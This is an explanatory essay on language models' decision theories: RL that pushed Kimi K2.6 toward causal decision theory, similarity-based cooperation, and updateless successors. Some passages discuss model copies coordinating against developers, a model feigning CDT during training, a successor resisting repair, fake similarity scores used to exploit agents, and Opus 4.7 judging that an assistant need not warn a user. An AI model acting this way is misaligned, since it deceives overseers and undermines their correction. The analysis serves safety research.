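To detect the shift, the experimenters questioned the model before and after training, partly with DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions that grew out of work by Caspar Oesterheld and others in 2024. The questions concern Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a similar agent has done. 407 of the questions test capability and have correct answers, such as which option an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) would take. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes results for the benchmark, scores only the capability questions, on which random guessing gets 40% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of these right, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning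 Index* (2026).

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more favourable to EDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The cause is unclear. Better reasoners may find the arguments for EDT more convincing, or newer models may have learned from more text by people who already favour one-boxing.

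The attitude score is fairly imprecise. EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) recommend the same answer to most of the questions, so a high EDT score could equally come from a model that favours FDT. Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, also calls some of them "confounded", because a model might give the CDT answer for reasons that have nothing to do with CDT. Opus 4.7 departed at least partly from EDT in 33 responses, 16 of which were to confounded questions. Of the other 17, Cooper counted 13 on questions where EDT and FDT agree, so a preference for FDT wouldn't explain most of those 17.

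When one user put Newcomb's problem to seven leading models in early 2026, all seven took one box. Six of them also answered the smoking lesion problem, and all six chose to smoke, though Kimi K2.5 gave its answer with little confidence. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, as do some refined versions of EDT. The user then replaced the $1,000,000 with $1,001, and two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box would now be worth $990.99 on average and two boxes $1,010.01. An EDT agent would therefore switch as well, so the change need not mean that the two models lacked a consistent theory. The survey was informal, with only a few conversations per model, and the user suspected that asking for "personal" answers had influenced the results.

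The Kimi experimenters also asked more directly which decision theory is correct. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 of 100 samples. Fable 5 often added that it liked the wider family of theories developed on the online forum LessWrong.

### The training games

The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 prompts. Each prompt was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between Kimi and another instance with the same weights, which received the same text. In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. In another, two programs share a quota of requests and each decides whether to use only its half. Some prompts had hardly any story. For example, Kimi had to write a haiku, and a checker looked only for a mention of a river, which counted as cooperating.

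Half of the prompts used the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a lone defector gets 2. The other half raised that payoff to 10. The experimenters kept words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" and "twin" out of the prompts, but Kimi reliably recognised the game anyway.

At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The experimenters scored each answer by the average it would have earned against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far that score was above or below the group's average. They continued until Kimi's behaviour settled, which took 70 steps and about 36,000 answers. They trained only a LoRA, a small add-on to the model, and left the original weights unchanged.

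Sample answers to the market-stall prompt show how Kimi's reasoning changed. At step 1, Kimi notes that slashing prices pays better whatever the other vendor does. It then reasons that an identical model reading the same sheet will probably choose as it does, goes back and forth several times, and holds its price. At step 35 it still holds its price, after very long reasoning. By step 70 the answer is much shorter. Kimi again notes that the other vendor is the same model, but infers only that both will see that slashing is the better move, so it slashes its prices.

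### What changed outside the games

The experimenters asked the open question about the correct decision theory 1,000 times. The increase in CDT answers was too large to be chance (*p* ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁸). On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Another answer moved from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing with CDT. On balance, Kimi switched from EDT to CDT on about 32% of the questions where it had previously agreed only with EDT.

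Only 3 of the 24 answers concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, and 3 involved a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too. The remaining 3 were abstract questions. The effect therefore carried over to situations that looked quite different from the training games, although some were more similar to those games than they looked. For example, defecting against a copy has the same structure as taking both boxes when the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box equals the probability that the agent takes only that box.

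The benchmark is weaker evidence that Kimi's abstract views changed, because three abstract answers moved towards CDT and two moved back towards EDT. The main evidence for such a change comes from the open question and from another that the experimenters asked repeatedly. In the repeated question, they told Kimi that LessWrong users favoured one box by about nine to one in a 2013 survey, and asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. The share of samples in which Kimi chose CDT roughly doubled, from 11.8% before training to 25.4% afterwards, but remained a clear minority.

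Kimi's new view also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. Yet when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, the trained model concluded again that cooperation is rational and answered no in all 20 samples. A person who had come to accept CDT would be very unlikely to answer this way. Training seems to have made Kimi more likely to use the argument for defecting, without removing the argument for cooperating.

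After the training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, and the experimenters found any decline hard to distinguish from noise. It could still work out what each theory recommends, but it sided with CDT more often.

### Why the training rewarded defection

The scoring rule explains the change in behaviour. Suppose that a share *p* of a large group of answers cooperates, with the original payoffs:

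- a cooperating answer scores *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1
- a defecting answer scores *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*
- the group's average is *p* × (2*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × 2*p* = *p*

Relative to the average, a cooperating answer therefore scores *p* − 1, which is never above zero, and a defecting answer scores *p*, which is never below zero. Whenever a group contains both kinds of answer, the training makes defection more likely:

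| Share cooperating | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each update reinforces the answers that earned more than those they were compared with, but the model's average reward falls from 1 towards 0 as cooperation disappears.

A CDT agent does the same calculations when another agent, whose choice it cannot influence, is building a successor at the same time. The training also treats the other side's probability of cooperating as fixed, because it compares each answer with a set of other answers already recorded. It never compares a group that cooperates with a group that defects.

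One reader of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* objected that a falling score means the training algorithm is broken. Others replied that standard reinforcement learning improves a model against opponents that don't change, and that by this measure the training worked. Against the original, cooperative Kimi, a defector gets 2 and a cooperator gets 1. Against the trained Kimi, a defector gets 0 and a cooperator gets −1. Subtracting the group's average didn't cause the falling score either, because it reduces the noise in each update, and the raw scores would push the model in the same direction on average.

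With the larger temptation, however, the average is 9*p* − 8*p*², which rises from 1 to about 2.5 as cooperation falls to 56%, and then drops towards 0 as cooperation falls further. A developer watching the scores on those prompts could see them improve for some time while the model was learning to defect.

#### Defection is not the same as CDT

An agent can defect without accepting CDT. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt may choose differently. Suppose a model doesn't know how often it cooperates and thinks every frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely. Its copy will then make the same choice as it does with probability two thirds. Cooperating is worth ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ on average and defecting is worth ⅓ × 2 = ⅔, so an EDT agent would defect. This fits the earlier result that an EDT agent cooperates only with a twin that matches its choice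 more than 75% of the time. An EDT agent that knew exactly how often it cooperated would defect too, because it would learn nothing new about the copy from its own choice.

One commenter who generally favours FDT thinks that FDT should probably also recommend defecting under these training rules. The training reinforces only answers that score above average, so it reinforces nothing if all 16 answers cooperate or all 16 defect. A model that cared only about reinforcement would therefore gain nothing from universal cooperation.

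The training rewarded a move that several theories can justify, and Kimi came to endorse the theory that people most often associate with that move. We couldn't predict this from the scoring rule alone, because it also depends on what the model had already learned from text, where the usual argument for defecting against a copy is the causal one.

### The theorem on reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like environments

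The drift towards defection had a theoretical precedent. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents whose rewards depend on both the action they take and their policy, which is the set of probabilities with which they choose their actions. For example, a self-driving car may do better on any single day by driving carefully than by driving aggressively. But once other drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, they cut it off, and its journeys take longer.

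The paper considers value-based agents, which keep updating their estimates of how much reward each action brings and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*. This means that, given that the agent follows the policy, no other action would bring more reward than the ones it takes. If there were a better action, it would have a higher estimate, and the agent would move away from the policy.

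In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the second box adds 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not how a particular choice will turn out. Call the probability of one-boxing *x*:

- one box brings 10*x* on average
- two boxes bring 10*x* + 5
- the policy as a whole brings *x* × 10*x* + (1 − *x*) × (10*x* + 5) = 5 + 5*x*

The best policy is to always take one box, which brings 10. But two boxes bring 5 more than one box for every value of *x*, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. An agent that keeps trying both options can settle only on that policy, which brings 5. When an agent plays a symmetric game against its own policy, the ratifiable policies are those from which neither player would gain by deviating alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to always defect.

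A ratifiable policy is sometimes the best one. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, the best policy is to choose each move with probability one third, and some value-based agents learn it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a predictor sends Death to whichever of two cities it expects the agent to be in, so the best policy is to choose each city with probability one half. But an agent that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimated value can't converge on that policy, so its policy keeps changing.

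Bell and colleagues also show how one-boxing could persist. If the agent stops trying two-boxing, its estimate for that option may stay wrong, leaving it no reason to switch. Similarly, the scoring rule cannot change a model that always cooperates, because the model gives no defecting answers to reinforce. But Kimi sometimes defected from the start, and the experimenters had chosen prompts on which its rate of cooperation varied.

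The theorem doesn't strictly cover the Kimi experiment, which used GRPO, a method that adjusts the model's behaviour directly and keeps no table of estimates. But a similar argument applies. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so a difference in their scores can't be due to the policy. Only the action differs, and for a fixed policy, the action that CDT recommends scores higher.

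#### Exceptions that depend on the grader

The argument assumes that the reward comes from the actual payoffs. Laboratories also use rewards from an overseer, often another AI model, that judges how good an answer is. Oesterheld (2019) shows that the agent's behaviour then depends on two decision theories, the one it uses to pursue reward and the one the overseer uses to evaluate the action. An overseer that reasons like an EDT agent would expect a one-boxer to find the million, and might give it a high reward for that reason. Even an agent that pursued reward in a purely causal way would then learn to take one box.

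Other learning methods might avoid the problem by comparing whole policies. One commenter suggested evolutionary training. The developer would make many slightly altered versions of a model, have each play against copies of itself, and keep the versions that score best. A version that cooperates with its copies would score 1 per game, while one that defects would score 0. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests an agent that plans for the worst case among the environments it considers possible. The agent handles only small problems with a few outcomes, which are much simpler than training a language model.

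### Would commercial training have the same effect?

The experimenters think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They designed the environment to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't have a good estimate of its size in ordinary training. In realistic tasks, success would depend mostly on doing the work well, so the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier. Deliberate training in some other decision theory might also easily override the effect. But a company might train its models on far more than 36,000 interactions with other agents.

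Much depends on whom the company rewards. If several copies work on one project, the company would naturally give them all the same score. With the original payoffs, cooperating then adds 1 to the shared score whatever the other copy does, as it did for Schwarz's agents who value their twin's payoff as much as their own. The training therefore reinforces cooperation.

Commenters disagreed about what this would do to a model's decision theory. One expected it to push models away from CDT, because the reasoning that already leads them to cooperate with a copy is mostly non-causal. Another thought that commercial incentives would favour only the good coordination that Son-of-CDT, the successor a CDT agent would build, already provides, without any wider change in how the model reasons about agents it cannot influence. With a shared score, CDT recommends cooperating too, so the reward no longer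 distinguishes between the theories. The result would depend on which arguments the model happened to use to reach cooperation, and a developer could learn the result only by testing the model afterwards.

Competition between companies could also counteract the effect. One commenter compared the training to natural selection within a single population, where defectors spread. If users prefer models whose copies work well together, cooperative models could displace the others in the market. But that selection would be slower than training, because it acts on released models rather than individual answers.

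The stated views of leading models are some evidence that the effect doesn't yet dominate commercial training. If companies were doing a lot of this kind of multi-agent training, we would expect newer models to lean towards CDT, but they lean further away from it than older models do. A developer of DTBench concludes that companies aren't yet relying heavily on such training. Models may instead be learning to act on CDT while still speaking well of its rivals.

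#### Stated views and behaviour

Nearly all the evidence about Kimi's views outside the training games comes from its answers to questions. One commenter doubts that a model has a single preference that could be found by asking such questions. People who bring up FDT are usually enthusiasts, so a model might name it because the user seems to want that answer. This could reasonably explain some of the agreement on FDT, but it doesn't easily explain why Kimi's answers changed, since the experimenters used the same wording before and after training.

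Mallen gives a reason to expect the behaviour itself to generalise, at least in a model that cares only about the reward for its current task. If such a model gave up some of that reward to cooperate with copies working on other tasks, training would gradually remove the habit. The model would also have little reason to hide its decision theory to protect it, since it isn't trying to achieve anything later. The argument depends on that assumption about motives, because a model with longer-term aims could imitate CDT during training and abandon it afterwards, just as it could pretend to share its developers' goals.

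### How models treat partners that resemble them

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and telling each one how similar its partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They sampled each decision 10 times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models responded strongly to the score: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Kimi K2.6, the model from the training experiment. None cooperated at 0%, and all switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even against a partner described as 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of samples when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at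 every score.

The models' written reasoning suggests that the six cooperated out of self-interest, not kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another model check each piece of reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for its own payoff was important in every model's reasoning, and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the score rose, and reached 96% in some conditions. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker it could not control, as CDT recommends.

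Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium based on similarity to describe this behaviour. Suppose that both players cooperate, and that if one switches to defecting, the other also switches with probability *b*. With the payoffs used above, switching gives an expected payoff of *b* × 0 + (1 − *b*) × 2, compared with 1 for cooperating. Cooperation is therefore stable if *b* is greater than one half. A CDT agent would reject this calculation unless its own switch caused the other's.

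The study gives some reassurance that models don't just state non-causal views, since most of the models acted on such reasoning in a game. It also makes the training result more worrying, because without the training, Kimi K2.6 cooperated with a 100% similar partner in all 10 samples, and the training taught it to defect in almost exactly that situation. But these were single decisions in hypothetical games, with few samples and several fairly small models, and cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players.

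#### A score that means nothing

A similarity score should matter only if it helps predict what the partner will do. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Some sources were relevant, such as answers to Newcomb-like problems, but others were random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, yet when such a score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

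Anyone who can invent a convincing similarity score could exploit a model that cooperates with similar partners. A company's agent might tell a rival's agent that the two are 95% alike, wait for it to cooperate and then defect. Training models to be more suspicious would protect them, but careless training might teach them that a partner's similarity never matters, which is close to what Kimi learned.

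Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. With scores based on moral judgements or personality questions, the models cooperated enough to get about 72% of what they could have gained over mutual defection. With scores based on a very hard knowledge test, they got less than 2%, because their answers differed so much that they nearly always defected. When the models judged their similarity for themselves, they got between 40% and 80%. They tended to judge the other model to be very similar to themselves even when its answers were quite different from their own, especially after reading its reasoning.

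In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), Chan points out that different models need more than an inclination to cooperate with similar agents if they are to coordinate at a distance. They may also need advanced abilities, which a game that supplies the similarity score does not test.

### Whether a CDT model would be safer

Some people regard the drift towards CDT as good news. To act against their developers in secret, copies of a model might have to coordinate without communicating, for example by each not reporting the others in the expectation that they would do the same. An EDT model could treat its own silence as evidence that the others would stay silent, and an FDT model could treat their silence as logically tied to its own. A CDT model would consider only what its own report would cause. One commenter says the tendency to encourage CDT is perhaps the only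 property of reinforcement learning that makes people safer by default.

The experimenters accept that CDT might make some ways of seizing power harder for misaligned models, but they also see drawbacks. Agents that don't cooperate with their copies might fight over resources within a company and weaken its internal security. CDT could also lead a model to miss opportunities for cooperation that might matter a great deal in the long run. Another drawback would be the losses to blackmailers and clever sellers described in the previous section.

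The safety argument is most convincing for copies that each want something for themselves, such as a high score on their own task, and much weaker for copies that share a goal. Two copies that both want the same act of sabotage to succeed aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because each values what the other achieves as much as what it achieves itself. CDT then recommends helping, as long as that makes success more likely. Several CDT copies could still fail to coordinate if each expected the others not to act, but they would have no motive to betray one another. Developers who relied on CDT for protection would therefore need to know what their models want, and they would need the protection less if they knew.

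Shared training could also undermine the safeguard. A company that rewards its agents as a team teaches them to support one another on the task, whichever decision theory they favour. One commenter expects such agents to become hostile only to outsiders, in which case a group of them could still work together against a human supervisor.

### Choosing a training set-up

An AI system that designs its successor's training can affect the successor's decision theory through choices that look like technical details, such as whether to score copies separately or as a team, and whether to base the reward on payoffs or on another model's judgement. It might score copies separately because this shows more clearly which answers were good, without considering decision theory. If the successor otherwise did its work well, ordinary performance tests might not reveal anything wrong.

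A designer who is aware of the problem could try to prevent it by having the model first choose the policy that it would selfishly want every copy in its position to follow, and then act on that policy. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* says that this would defeat the training in its experiment, because the model would always cooperate and leave no defections to reinforce. That is correct for the 16 prompts where a lone defector gets 2. But where a lone defector gets 10, the best policy for all copies is to cooperate only 56% of the time, so the model would still sometimes defect and the training would reinforce those defections.

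The experimenters discuss the same difficulty for a payoff of 4, where the best shared policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that can't randomise reliably might drift from that figure until it always defected. They suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers, because they consider it dangerous to teach a model to randomise internally. Another idea is to tell the model to use CDT during the games, in the hope that it will attribute the behaviour to the instruction and not carry it over elsewhere. But the instruction could also produce more defection for the training to reinforce. The experimenters propose testing such measures by having one team design realistic training that encourages CDT while another tries to counteract it.

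Checking for the effect is easier than preventing it. Asking Kimi the 130 attitude questions before and after training would have revealed the change, and the experimenters could reverse it by removing the add-on. A developer who checks in time can similarly restore the weights stored before training. If nobody checks and the model then designs its own successors, its preference for CDT may persist for the reasons given in the previous section.

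An AI researcher might not raise the matter unprompted. In one of DTBench's confounded questions, a user asks an AI assistant whether her program will behave as desired, and the assistant notices that the program will make an agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Cooper reports that Claude Opus 4.7, asked whether the assistant must warn her, answered "No" all four times. It may have taken "must" to mean a strict obligation, and it might still have mentioned the side effect in practice. But the user had specifically asked for concerns, and an assistant that left this one out would have let the change go ahead.

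## A successor that decides without updating on what it learns

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) acts as it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to acting, so it doesn't need the commitments that CDT and EDT agents often wish they had made. An AI researcher who had seen CDT successors lose money to blackmailers might well choose UDT for the next model. But a UDT agent judges its choices by its starting beliefs, and if those beliefs are bad, it can keep acting on them long after it has learned that they are wrong.

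### Choosing a whole policy

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced the idea from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives a record of everything the AI has seen and remembers, and must return an output. It evaluates how every world covered by its preferences, including worlds that don't fit the record, would go if it returned a given output whenever it received that record. An ordinary agent would use the record to rule out the worlds that don't fit, then pick the best act for those that remain.

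In a later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses all its outputs together by picking a policy, which gives an action for each thing it might observe. It scores each policy by multiplying the starting probability of each possible world by how good the outcome would be there if it followed the policy, then adding up the results. It follows the policy with the highest total. McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that the agent can do this calculation before it receives any input and never needs to do another.

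Dai made the change because an agent that picks one output at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it pressed red the first time, it presses red the second time. An agent that compares whole policies presses green both times.

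A UDT agent still responds to information, because its policy can contain instructions such as "if the light is red, stop". In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score bases each prediction on the balls that are left, as an agent that updated its beliefs would. The two kinds of agent act differently only when an agent's action after one observation affects how well it does in worlds where it would have observed something else.

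### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example of such a situation comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A perfectly honest and accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns this after the coin has landed tails, and will never meet the predictor again.

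From a point of view that doesn't yet include the result of the toss, the two policies are worth:

- pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refuse on tails: $0

Once the agent has seen tails, however, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. CDT and EDT agents therefore refuse, while a UDT agent pays. Before the toss, even the CDT and EDT agents would have accepted an offer to bind themselves to paying.

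One of Nesov's readers offers a version in which paying feels more natural. A prize van arrives in your street with two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel they owed Bob $100, though they would have to go on living next to him, unlike the predictor.

Another reader imagines a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anybody who would refuse to pay the first. If an agent will meet one of the two but doesn't know which, the paying policy is better only if the chance of meeting the second is below about 33%. The right response to the first predictor therefore depends on the probability the agent originally gave to meeting the second. Many of a UDT agent's choices depend on its starting beliefs in this way, so whoever sets those beliefs also settles those choices.

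### Why a researcher might build an updateless successor

Demski and colleagues note that a CDT or EDT agent might want to enforce a contract by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it, but would see no point in carrying out a costly punishment once someone had broken it. A UDT agent would carry out the punishment if doing so was part of the best policy. It needs no penalty clause or special modification to keep its promises, and it never regrets its policy when judging by its starting beliefs.

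That also makes it stable. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, this stability is critical for a safe AI system that may build its own successors, because self-modification is inherently risky. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, assuming that the agent's results depend only on how it behaves and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification is then worth exactly as much as another that produces the same behaviour without it, and the agent has already compared that other policy with all the rest.

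This result is attractive to a researcher who wants a successor's good qualities to last through many generations. But Demski and colleagues call it "not very satisfying", because no realistic agent can work out its response to every possible observation in one calculation. They prove a similar result for the version that chooses one output at a time, but it needs strong assumptions about how well the agent can judge its own future decisions.

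The theorem also holds for any prior (the agent's starting beliefs), including a bad one. An agent with a bad prior has no more reason to modify itself than an agent with a good one, because it judges the modification using its own prior.

### When the starting beliefs are wrong

In an invented example of how this could go wrong, an AI researcher builds an updateless successor that will meet many predictors offering the bargain above, but with a biased coin. The researcher doesn't know the bias and, averaging over the possibilities, puts the chance of the favourable side at 5%, but the true chance is 0.1%. The predictors give the $10,000 only to agents that would pay the $100 whatever they had learned about the coin.

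- value of paying at 5%: 0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405 per encounter
- value of paying at 0.1%: 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90 per encounter

Paying is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 1%. After 5,000 encounters, the successor has won about five times, although it first expected about 250 wins. It can work out that the true chance is close to 0.1%, and will report that figure if asked, but it still compares policies using its original estimate of 5%. It therefore keeps paying and loses about $90,000 in every thousand encounters.

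A developer who tested only what the successor knew would find nothing wrong. The successor would also have a reason to resist repair because, judged by its starting beliefs, a version of itself that stopped paying would be worth $405 less per encounter.

If 5% was a careful estimate, the successor has merely lost a good bet, since a sensible policy can still turn out badly. But the researcher might equally have chosen a figure in a hurry that they would have corrected after another hour's thought, and the successor would rely on it just as much.

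The example also depends on what the predictors reward. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin in which the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay only if the odds are good enough. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of the tosses. The successor in the invented example would therefore stop paying if the predictors took its evidence into account. It is in danger only if it meets parties who reward agents for disregarding what they learn, or believes that it might.

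That belief could cause harm even if no such party existed. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent whose starting beliefs give a 50% chance to a world run by lizards. The lizards greatly reward any agent whose policy in every other world is to act on updated beliefs. If the agent turns out to live on Earth, it will refuse every counterfactual mugging for the sake of a reward in a world it knows it isn't in. An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn about an unfamiliar world, but broad beliefs give some weight to many strange worlds, any of which might determine what the agent does in this one.

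Demski also asks readers how long they would keep paying if the predictor came back every week and asked for another $100 because of the *same* toss. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have paid them $10,000 every week instead. The calculation is the same each time, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski expects that by the hundredth week, many people who were happy to pay at first will feel foolish. An imagined opponent in his essay insists that UDT departs from the locally best action only for a good reason, and Demski answers that a reason according to the prior need not be a good reason.

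### Soto's trade-off

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that the difficulty in these cases is more general than a badly chosen prior, which a more careful builder could avoid. For every piece of information, an agent can choose whether to let its actions depend on it. If it does, it can respond better to its situation, but anyone who can predict that response can take advantage of it.

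Soto uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who plans to watch the other and swerve if necessary will never crash, but a rival who knows this will drive straight. A driver who has resolved to go straight whatever happens can't be bullied this way, but will crash into anyone who has made the same resolution.

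Soto argues that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, others can exploit that dependence too. If it doesn't, the agent is still being updateless and has to decide from its prior. He knows of no general rule that would tell an agent, whatever its prior, which information is safe to act on.

Choosing when the prior stops changing is therefore a commitment, and possibly a very early one. Soto imagines an agent that thinks for three seconds about the danger of being exploited and decides to be aggressive forever. It can't know what it has failed to consider. A researcher who fixes a successor's prior similarly commits the successor to every policy that follows from that prior, including many that nobody has worked out.

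Greater intelligence may not help much. Soto compares the problem to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which gets no easier as a player improves, because the copy improves too. Very capable systems would find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a slightly larger share. He thinks it unlikely (below 50%) that most superintelligent systems will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they will coordinate easily from the start.

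He is also unsure which kind of agent would do better in the long run. Agents that bet everything on their prior gain a lot if it is right but may be ruined if it is wrong. Agents that always respond to what they learn avoid the worst conflicts, but agents that exploit them could gradually take most of what they have.

### Replies to Soto

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent is never afraid of information. In his view, such an agent reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it loses nothing by knowing more. Soto accepts this description but says his argument doesn't depend on the agent fearing information. His updateless agent may know everything about its rival, but it relies on a possibly mistaken prior to decide whether that knowledge should change its actions.

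Other commenters deny that updateless agents would get into commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done. One argues that such races occur only if learning that a rival has already committed hurts an agent. In a game of Chicken, an updateless agent that finds its rival committed to driving straight doesn't have to swerve. It can drive straight often enough to leave the rival worse off than if it had cooperated, and a rival that foresees this has no reason to commit.

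This would work if the rival's prior led it to expect such resistance. But Soto points out that the rival may have its own idea of a fair outcome and a policy of punishing anyone who insists on a different one. Two perfectly updateless agents can still end up in conflict because they started with different beliefs about each other. The reply is therefore strongest for agents that share a prior, such as copies of one model, and weakest for successors whose builders chose their priors separately.

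Another commenter argues that it makes no sense to say one program decides before another, because each only discovers what it was always going to do. Soto agrees that there is already a fact about what each program will output, but neither program knows it while still calculating. One of them might believe that if it stops thinking early and settles on aggression, the other is more likely to notice and give way. Such beliefs may be rare in a mature system, but Soto worries more about a young one, whose beliefs about other agents could still be wild when it makes its first commitments.

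A third commenter notes that an agent benefits from its commitments only if others can predict it better than chance, and that an agent can make itself hard to predict, for instance by basing its choice on obscure details of its own past. An agent that did this would also lose much of the benefit of UDT, since the predictor in the counterfactual mugging pays only agents that it expects would pay when asked.

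### Uncertainty about logical facts

A mathematical fact could replace the coin in these examples. Soto uses whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might give each answer a 50% probability, and would then want to commit to paying, just as with a coin. To follow that policy, an agent would have to keep acting as if the digit were uncertain even after calculating it.

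One commenter proposes a compromise in which an agent updates on what it calculates but not on what it observes. This agent would still pay in the original mugging, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose money in the version with pi, but the commenter expects such cases to be rare. Soto doubts that calculation and observation can be sharply separated. He also thinks that cases like the one with pi may be common in bargaining, because an agent can learn what a rival will do by reasoning about it. The compromise also would not help the successor in the invented example, which learned about its coin by observation.

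An agent that was also updateless about mathematics would rely on its earliest mathematical beliefs, formed before it had time to think. These can be almost anything, which is why Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible". If the agent acted on the commitments those beliefs recommend, its behaviour would be more or less arbitrary. Dai left this problem open in 2009 and assumed that the AI had a "mathematical intuition" to handle it. Demski and colleagues suggest conditions on an agent's beliefs that might let it behave as if it had updated whenever that was an advantage, but these are still conjectures.

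### Which starting point to use

Even without mathematical uncertainty, it is hard to say which beliefs count as the starting ones. In Nesov's story, the agent first hears of the bargain after the coin has landed, so it never knew about the bargain without also knowing the result. The $4,950 is calculated from a point of view the agent never had, and Demski notes that whoever applies UDT to the story has to construct that point of view.

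It isn't clear how far back such a construction should go. Few adults would want to be bound by the policy that seemed best to them at age six. An agent stripped of everything it has learned might not even know that 2 + 2 is 4, and nobody can say what policy it would choose. For an AI system, the starting point could be the end of training, its release, or the moment before a particular negotiation. These would lead to different policies, and UDT can't be used to choose between them, because it needs a prior before it can evaluate anything.

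In a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one participant suggests that an AI should do what its creator would want, by returning the output its creator would have written down in advance, given enough time and computing power to consider every possible input. This gives a definite starting point, and the AI would pay in the counterfactual mugging. But when one AI system builds another, the creator may have an unsuitable prior, which the successor would inherit.

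### Open-minded updatelessness

The best-developed repair lets the agent revise its prior in certain circumstances. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) deals with agents that have not thought of some possibility at all, as distinct from giving it a low probability. In the paper's terms, a closed-minded agent sticks to its policy when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of that possibility at the outset, and follows the policy that looks best under that prior.

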